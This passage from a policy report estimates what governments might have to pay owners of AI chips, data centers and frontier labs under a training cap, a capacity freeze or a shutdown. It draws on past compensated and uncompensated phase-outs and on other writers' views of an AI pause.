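| Alberta coal | 1.36 billion Canadian dollars | Part of book value | Higher expected profits; mines | Not known |
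| British slave owners | £20 million, plus forced labor | Past sale prices | Any payment to the enslaved | 44% of assessed value in cash |
| US Prohibition | Nothing | A year's notice instead | All losses | 0% |
| Australian guns | About 300 million Australian dollars | Price lists | | Close to listed value |
| British handguns | About £90 million | Flat rate, list or valuation | Dealers' future business | Close to listed value |
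| US tobacco quotas | About $10 billion | Fixed sum per pound | | Not known |
| Chinese tutoring | Nothing | | All losses | 0% |
| Nvidia's H20 | Nothing | | Stock, obligations and sales | 0% of the $4.5 billion charge |
| Anthropic's models | None known | | Lost sales | Probably 0% |
| Danish mink | Up to 19 billion kroner | Animals, equipment, future income | | Possibly above market value |

### What predicts payment

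Comparisons within one country are the most informative because the courts and constitution stay the same. In both Dutch industries, owners given a long transition got no compensation for the years after it, but the government paid when it shortened that transition. Short notice alone does not guarantee payment, since China's tutoring companies and Anthropic had almost no warning and were not compensated. Short notice seems to matter most where courts can enforce a promise about timing.

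Specific promises also explain the German nuclear case better than the distinction between assets and expectations does. Governments that may want to limit AI later should therefore be careful about granting long guarantees now, but many are granting them to attract data centers.

Legal title is a good predictor of compensation when the government collects the property, as with guns, but a poor one otherwise. Brewers owned their breweries outright and got nothing, while tobacco farmers had only a government permission and received $10 billion.

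Bargaining power explains most of the payments that no court required. India and China could have stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, British slave owners could have delayed abolition, and German lignite producers could have fought the closures in court for years. In an AI agreement, the participating governments would have more of this power than the companies. The United States might pay a country that hosts large data centers to join, and that country could decide how much of the money to pass on to the data centers' owners.

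The effect of public blame on payment is harder to judge. The idea that blamed industries receive less fits Prohibition and Chinese tutoring, where governments saw the industry itself as the problem, and Danish mink, where the government was partly at fault. But British abolitionists condemned slave owners as strongly as anyone has condemned an industry, and the owners still received one of the largest payments in the table relative to the government's budget. Blame probably reduces payment only when the owners are too weak to block the law.

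### How the choice of cases could mislead

Famous cases are more likely to involve large payments or long lawsuits. Governments tighten safety and pollution rules all the time, usually without paying anyone, and few people would call these changes phase-outs. If a list included every such rule, payment would look much rarer.

The opposite bias is also possible, since a list of completed phase-outs leaves out bans that never passed because owners demanded more than governments would pay. The cases therefore cannot show how much compensation the most powerful owners would require.

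The percentages are not comparable either, because each is a share of a different amount. Germany's 13% is a share of what the owners claimed, and owners have reason to claim high, so the payment may have covered a much larger share of their real loss. Britain's 44% is a share of officials' valuation. Moorburg's 3% is a share of construction cost, most of which Vattenfall had probably lost before the auction. Averaging these percentages would not help predict an AI settlement.

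Most of these industries were also small or shrinking. Coal plants faced rising carbon prices and mink farmers faced weak demand, while chemical companies had substitutes to sell. Most AI owners expect their business to grow enormously, so they would probably resist harder and ask for more. The sums would also be much larger. The AI chips and data centers running in the United States at the end of 2026 are worth about $770 billion, 77 times the tobacco buyout. Only the payment to slave owners was comparable relative to the government's budget. It equaled 40% of a year's spending, which for the US federal government would be almost $3 trillion. A government that pays full price for handguns might not do so for assets that cost a tenth of its yearly budget.

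## How large the bill could be under three kinds of limit

A training cap that took effect at the end of 2026 would cost owners roughly $1.7 trillion to $4.1 trillion, a capacity freeze $3.9 trillion to $6.3 trillion, and a shutdown $6.7 trillion to $8 trillion. Most of each total is the value of expected growth, which governments did not pay for in any past phase-out. This report calculated these totals by combining the earlier estimates, and some inputs are little better than informed guesses.

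| Loss to owners, in billions of dollars | Training cap | Capacity freeze | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed assets | 110–410 | Gain of 230 to loss of 450 | 930–1,540 |
| Unfulfilled commitments | 130–290 | 520–830 | 520–830 |
| Power | 0–10 | 0–110 | 20–250 |
| Subtotal | 240–710 | 290–1,390 | 1,470–2,620 |
| Expected growth value | 1,500–3,400 | 3,600–4,900 | 5,200–5,400 |
| Total, rounded | 1,700–4,100 | 3,900–6,300 | 6,700–8,000 |

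### What each row assumes

The installed assets are the $1.15 trillion of chips and data centers in use, plus about $230 billion of equipment and buildings that owners have paid for but are not yet using. Both figures could be 25% too high or too low. The share of value lost is taken from the one-gigawatt site, which loses 11–24% under the cap and just under 90% under the shutdown. Under the freeze, the result ranges from a 13% loss to a 16% gain. The high figure for the freeze also assumes that owners are barred from installing what suppliers have delivered and lose 90% of its value, while the low figure assumes they can finish installing it.

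The high figure for commitments under a freeze or shutdown is the earlier estimate of $830 billion, which includes $630 billion of profit that suppliers expected. The low figure includes only half of that profit, because Alphabet may buy less than its contracts allow or a slump may force prices down. The low and high figures for the cap are the ends of the earlier range for equipment and cloud contracts.

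In the low case for power, companies resell their electricity at the contract price after a shutdown and lose only grid charges. In the high case, they lose $40 on every megawatt-hour and have also signed agreements for unbuilt sites that would draw as much power as all the existing ones. The size of those agreements is a guess, since nobody publishes a total. A freeze strands only the agreements for unbuilt sites. The high figure for a cap assumes that a tenth of existing sites close.

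The growth row covers only Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI. Under the cap, the two labs lose between half and all of their growth value. Nvidia loses 15% to 30% of its December 4 price, the range implied by its fall on September 14 if the weekend's news raised the chance of a limit by 10 to 20 percentage points. Under the freeze, the labs lose at least three-quarters of their growth value, and Nvidia keeps a business worth $0.2 trillion to $0.9 trillion, depending on whether it may sell replacement chips. The shutdown also wipes out the $440 billion value of the labs' existing models. The low figures use the $1.3 trillion valuation of Anthropic instead of $1.75 trillion.

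Nvidia's share price already includes much of the profit in the commitments row, so the growth figures for the freeze and the shutdown leave that profit out. They also omit the other chipmakers, which would lose, and the hyperscalers, which might gain. The totals are therefore a poor forecast of how far the whole stock market would fall.

### The closest published estimate

There seems to be no published estimate of what it would cost to compensate owners for a pause. Peter McCluskey's *Financial costs of an AI pause* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) comes closest, but it estimates the fall in market value. McCluskey wanted to protect his own investments and to predict how strongly people would oppose a pause. He imagines an international agency that restricts AI development for two years from the start of 2028, slowing progress to a fifth of its normal speed and cutting spending on training by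 90%.

In his median case, the S&P 500 immediately falls 27.8%, a loss of $20 trillion, and is still down $12.7 trillion a year later.

| Sector | Value before the pause | Immediate loss | Loss after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | $8 trillion | 56% | 50% |
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | 34% | 24% |
| Frontier labs | $3 trillion | 69% | 64% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | 44% | 34% |
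| Companies outside AI | $35 trillion | 12% | 1% |

His figure for the labs is consistent with the estimate for the training cap above, under which they lose 39–81% of their value. His figure for chipmakers is about twice Nvidia's largest estimated loss under the cap, perhaps because he assumes a binding pause, while investors in September were reacting to calls for a slowdown.

The largest disagreement is over hyperscalers. McCluskey estimates that they would lose $7.5 trillion, although most of their share prices rose on September 14. He assumes that share prices before the pause are not a bubble and that, without a pause, economic growth climbs to 30% a year by 2040. By then, AI revenue in his model reaches $200 trillion a year, well above the world's present output. Stopping investment would be disastrous for hyperscalers if they could expect a share of that revenue, but they might be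 better off stopping if Gartner is right that much of the spending will never earn back its cost.

### Three rules for paying

Governments could pay only what courts would order, cover physical assets and cancellation costs minus salvage value, or fully compensate owners for everything in the table.

| Bill, in trillions of dollars | Training cap | Capacity freeze | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal minimum | Close to zero | 0–0.3 | Possibly zero if owners keep the chips; 0.7–1.4 if governments collect them |
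| Physical assets and cancellation costs | 0.1–0.4 | 0.2–0.8 | 1.1–2.0 |
| Full market value | 1.7–4.1 | 4.1–6.3 | 6.7–8.0 |

The legal minimum for a freeze depends on whether courts side with owners of half-built sites and owners of delivered chips that they are not allowed to install. For a shutdown in which governments collect the hardware, the low figure is based on the chips' book value and the high figure on their expected earnings. European and Chinese owners might receive less than that, and the figures exclude claims under investment treaties.

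The middle rule covers the loss on installed assets, the loss on power, and the $200 billion that suppliers have already spent on unfinished orders, but not the profit that suppliers expected. Under a cap, deliveries continue, so there are no cancellation costs. Compensation at full market value under a freeze starts at $4.1 trillion, rather than the $3.9 trillion in the table of losses, because governments would have to pay the losers but could not collect from owners whose chips had gained value.

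Governments might prefer to buy the hardware outright. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, a blog post that favors getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, suggests buying out the companies involved. It also suggests paying people who hand in unaccounted-for chips, "perhaps with a big mark-up", but gives no sum. A 50% mark-up on all the hardware would raise the $0.7–1.4 trillion to $1–2.1 trillion. It would also let anyone buy new chips at the normal price and sell them to the government at a profit, unless chip sales had already stopped.

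Under a training cap, a government that bought the one-gigawatt site for its full $38 billion would own something worth $29–34 billion for inference, so its net cost would be $4–9 billion. It could run the site as part of a public cloud like the one in *After the AI Crash*, whereas after a shutdown it would be left with a building and scrap hardware.

### What moves the bill most

The size of the bill depends far more on the payment rule than on the estimate for any single asset. The next table starts from about $1.6 trillion, the middle of the range for a shutdown in which governments pay for physical assets and cancellation costs, and changes one assumption at a time.

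| Change | Effect on the $1.6 trillion |
|---|---|
| Governments also pay growth value for Nvidia and the two labs | Adds $5.2–5.4 trillion |
| The limit is a training cap | Subtracts $1.3 trillion |
| Governments also pay suppliers' expected profit on orders | Adds $0.3–0.6 trillion |
| A slump has already cut the earnings of chips and sites by 30% | Subtracts $0.4 trillion |
| The installed stock is 25% larger or smaller | Adds or subtracts $0.3 trillion |
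| Servers last three years instead of six | Subtracts $0.2 trillion |
| Power resells at a loss of $40 per megawatt-hour instead of $20 | Adds $0.1 trillion |

*Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs analysis (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), lists the useful life of AI chips among the four assumptions that most affect the size of the whole build-out. Useful life has much less effect on the bill, because most of the chips are new. A shorter life increases spending on the build-out, since companies must replace chips sooner, but it reduces the bill, since the chips they already own are worth less.

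Under the full-market-value rule, the date chosen for share prices would affect the bill more than anything in the lower half of the table. Nvidia was worth $2.7 trillion more in early October than on December 4, so using October's price would add that much to the bill for a shutdown.

A freeze with a firm end date would cost much less than one that investors expect to last. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center over $500 million, a little more than 5% of its value. At $44 billion per gigawatt, the spending that Gartner's forecast implies for 2027 would buy about 27 gigawatts, so delaying all of it by a year would cost owners around $130 billion. In Bayesian Investor's model, however, the length of the pause makes little difference. The index falls 27.5% for a one-year pause and 29.6% for a four-year one, probably because he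 expects regulation to keep slowing progress after the pause ends, so investors lose most of the same future growth in both cases.

### Compared with AI spending and national output

AI providers will spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure in 2026, according to *More than $3.5 trillion in AI infrastructure spending at risk by 2030* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). Paying for physical assets and cancellation costs after a shutdown would equal one to two years of the industry's spending at that rate. Under a training cap, compensation by the same rule would equal at most five months of spending.

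The International Monetary Fund expects the United States to produce $32.6 trillion of goods and services in 2026, according to Software Strategies Blog. World output is probably about $125 trillion. The shutdown bill of $1.1–2.0 trillion would be 3–6% of a year's American output, or 1–2% of the world's. Full market value would be 21–25% of American output, or 5–6% of the world's.

If the United States paid 72% of the $1.1–2.0 trillion, matching its share of the world's AI computing power, it would owe $0.8–1.4 trillion, or 11–20% of a year's federal spending. A government could borrow that much, as governments did during the pandemic, but Congress would be voting to give much of it to some of the world's richest companies.

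### Waiting a year or two

The stock of chips and data centers changes each year by what companies buy minus what wears out. If servers are depreciated over six years and buildings over 20, the stock at the end of 2026 will lose about $200 billion of book value a year. The stock will keep growing unless spending falls sharply, to around that level.

If spending rises steadily from $1 trillion in 2026 and adds up to Gartner's total of $6 trillion for 2027 through 2030, companies will spend about $1.2 trillion in 2027 and $1.4 trillion in 2028. The table compares this path with two others, assuming that cancellation costs and power losses grow in proportion to the stock. The bills are for a shutdown in which governments pay for physical assets and cancellation costs.

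| Spending after 2026 | Stock, end of 2027 | Stock, end of 2028 | Bill, end of 2027 | Bill, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to $0.5 trillion a year | $1.6 trillion | $1.8 trillion | $1.9 trillion | $2.1 trillion |
| Follows Gartner's forecast | $2.3 trillion | $3.2 trillion | $2.6 trillion | $3.7 trillion |
| Grows 70% a year, the recent trend for hyperscalers | $2.8 trillion | $5.1 trillion | $3.2 trillion | $5.8 trillion |

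Under Gartner's forecast, each year of delay adds about $1 trillion to the bill for a shutdown. The bill for a training cap would rise from under $0.3 trillion at the end of 2026 to about $0.6 trillion at the end of 2028.

These figures use book value, but Gartner made its forecast to warn that companies may have to write off almost half of the spending. If they had already written off that share before a limit came, the bill at the end of 2028 would be about $2 trillion instead of $3.7 trillion. The fastest path is also the least likely to last because 凤凰网 reports that Alphabet and Meta already spend more cash than they bring in.

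Cancellation costs could grow faster than the stock. Alphabet's contract commitments were nearly eight times as large in October 2026 as a year earlier, according to 凤凰网, though part of the increase may come from a change in how Alphabet counts them. Leases that have not yet begun have grown more slowly than these commitments. 鲍's *天量资本开支的“来源* cites a Goldman Sachs count of about $1 trillion for the hyperscalers earlier in 2026, and by November five companies reported $1.3 trillion, according to Sean's *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (2026).

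### Paying more than the law requires

If each year of delay adds $1 trillion to the bill, a government that expects to need a shutdown eventually has a financial reason to be generous now. Suppose it could settle with owners at the end of 2026 by paying 25% more than the $1.6 trillion, or $2 trillion. If refusing would delay the agreement by a year, it would owe $2.6 trillion under the same rule, even without the extra 25%. Paying the extra $0.4 trillion in 2026 would therefore leave it $0.6 trillion better off and avoid a year of whatever danger the limit is meant to prevent.

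Governments have often paid to win consent, as they did with German lignite producers and with India and China in the Montreal Protocol. But compensating for physical assets in AI would send most of the money to cloud companies, their lenders and their landlords, whose consent may not be the hardest to get. Nvidia owns few of the chips and buildings but would lose $2.4–3.1 trillion of market value under a freeze. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing and would also lose most of their value, so all three companies would still have strong reasons to fight the limit.

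Paying full market value would satisfy them, but it would make the bill under a freeze at least five times as large. Allowing sales of replacement chips would be a cheaper way to soften Nvidia's opposition, because it would preserve about $0.7 trillion of the company's value without public money. But owners would then have newer, faster chips, so governments would have to make them retire enough old ones to keep total computing power constant.

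The governments of countries that supply the chip industry may matter more than any company. According to the blog post on dismantling the supply chain, the chain's most critical parts are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany. Taiwan would lose a large part of its exports under a freeze, and nothing in American law would entitle it to compensation. Payments to such countries would add to the figures above.

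### How a promise to pay can raise investment

A government that promises compensation in advance is offering free insurance. Suppose a company can build a $100 million cluster that will be worth $115 million if no limit comes and $20 million if one does, and it puts the chance of a limit at 25%. The cluster is worth $91 million on average, so the company should not build it. If the government promises to refund the cost, less salvage value, when it imposes a limit, the company can no longer end up with less than $100 million. The cluster is then worth $111 million to the company on average, so it builds. The project still destroys $9 million of value on average, but taxpayers now bear an expected cost of $20 million.

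Economists worked out this problem for land. *The Taking of Land* (Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro, 1984) showed that owners who expect full payment if the government takes their land will build too much on it, because they ignore the chance that the building will be demolished. Paying nothing removes that incentive, and so does a fixed payment that doesn't depend on what the owner builds.

Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, extended the argument to changes in the law generally. A company gets no compensation for building a factory that turns out not to be needed, and he saw little reason to treat the risk of a new law differently. Investors can spread both kinds of risk by owning many different assets. This is fairly convincing for shareholders in Microsoft or Alphabet, who can sell their shares at any time, but less so for a town that borrowed to build a substation.

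The main argument on the other side, which Blume and his colleagues recognized, is that officials who pay nothing for the losses they cause may ignore those losses and take too much. An AI limit that cost the treasury nothing could similarly last longer or cover more chips than the danger justifies. But a government that had to pay $1.6 trillion might put off a limit it badly needed, because its officials would see the bill at once, while the losses from a prevented disaster would never appear in a budget.

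The usual remedy is for governments to pay only for assets that companies bought before a cut-off date. Later purchases then don't affect the payment, which makes it much like the fixed payment in the 1984 paper. With a cut-off at the end of 2026, the bill for a shutdown would fall from $1.6 trillion at that date to about $1.3 trillion at the end of 2027 and $1.1 trillion at the end of 2028.

Announcing the cut-off could also slow investment before any limit exists. The company in the example would again have to account for the 25% chance of a limit, and would cancel its cluster. The cut-off would have to come as a surprise or be dated before the announcement, because buyers with a few months' warning would rush to order as much as they could.

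### Does money already invested block a limit?

Some people expect a pause to become harder as AI investment grows. *Anthropic Proposed a Global AI Pause*, a post by marcom that promotes a consultancy, puts global commitments at more than $7.6 trillion over five years and argues that "every data centre that breaks ground" creates a constituency against slowing down. It predicts that by the time governments could agree on a pause, the cost would be more than any of them would accept.

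The projection supports the direction of this argument, since the bill for a shutdown more than doubles in two years if spending follows Gartner's forecast. But $7.6 trillion is a poor measure of the obstacle, because it is close to Gartner's forecast of all AI capital spending from 2025 through 2030, and companies have not yet spent most of that money. Even in a shutdown, the combined loss on installed assets, commitments and power is at most $2.6 trillion. The money that companies can still decide not to spend is a reason to impose a limit early.

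Albert Wenger, a venture investor, takes nearly the opposite view in Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*. He wants the United States and China to limit how many gigawatts of data centers anyone may add, and thinks this would be good for every AI company. In his view, businesses will need years to absorb what current models can do, but no lab can slow down alone without falling behind. If all labs slowed down together, revenue could catch up with spending. He concedes that share prices would probably fall, but prefers a managed correction now to a worse one after companies have borrowed more.

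MacCarthy and Klaus make a similar case about the American backlash against data centers. They cite the analyst Paul Kedrosky, who thinks the backlash might save AI companies from themselves. In their own example, the industry can support only 100 new data centers but companies plan 1,000, and the backlash reduces the glut of 900.

Owners of installed chips could indeed gain up to $230 billion under a freeze. Buyers would also save money on any canceled equipment that would have earned them less than it cost. But Wenger's claim fails for Nvidia, which would lose at least $2.4 trillion. It is also doubtful for the labs, whose valuations depend on growth that a freeze would mostly prevent.

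*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models whether two profit-seeking AI companies would slow down without being forced to. Each company chooses between racing and pausing while safety research catches up. When the risk of a catastrophe is low, racing is stable, and two companies that are level on safety never settle into a permanent pause. At intermediate risk, either racing or pausing is stable, so each company does what it expects the other to do. When the risk is high, only pausing is stable. Companies that are level on safety also give up on pausing once their models are too far beyond what safety research can handle.

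The middle case is the most encouraging for compensation, because governments might need only to assure each lab that its rival will stop. Where the labs think the risk is low, governments would have to compel or pay them. The amount needed to get the labs to agree therefore depends partly on how dangerous they believe their own AI systems are. The model leaves out chipmakers, which would lose sales from any pause, however dangerous the systems were.

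Political events so far suggest that large investments do not protect the industry from every kind of limit. *The Cost of Not Building Data Centers* (Quaglione, 2026) reports that local opposition got at least $85 billion of American projects canceled in three years, and that New York's moratorium was the first by a state. But $85 billion is less than a tenth of what the industry will spend in 2026 alone. Blocking new data centers also costs governments much less than closing existing ones, and nobody has yet tried to close any that are earning money.

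Barnett suggests a different obstacle, which is that society's dependence on AI would be difficult to undo, though he rates the growing influence of AI companies as reversible. A government can compensate chip owners at a large but finite cost. If hospitals, banks and armies came to rely on the models that run on those chips, a shutdown would also harm them in ways the table does not include. A training cap would avoid that harm and most of the bill for physical assets.
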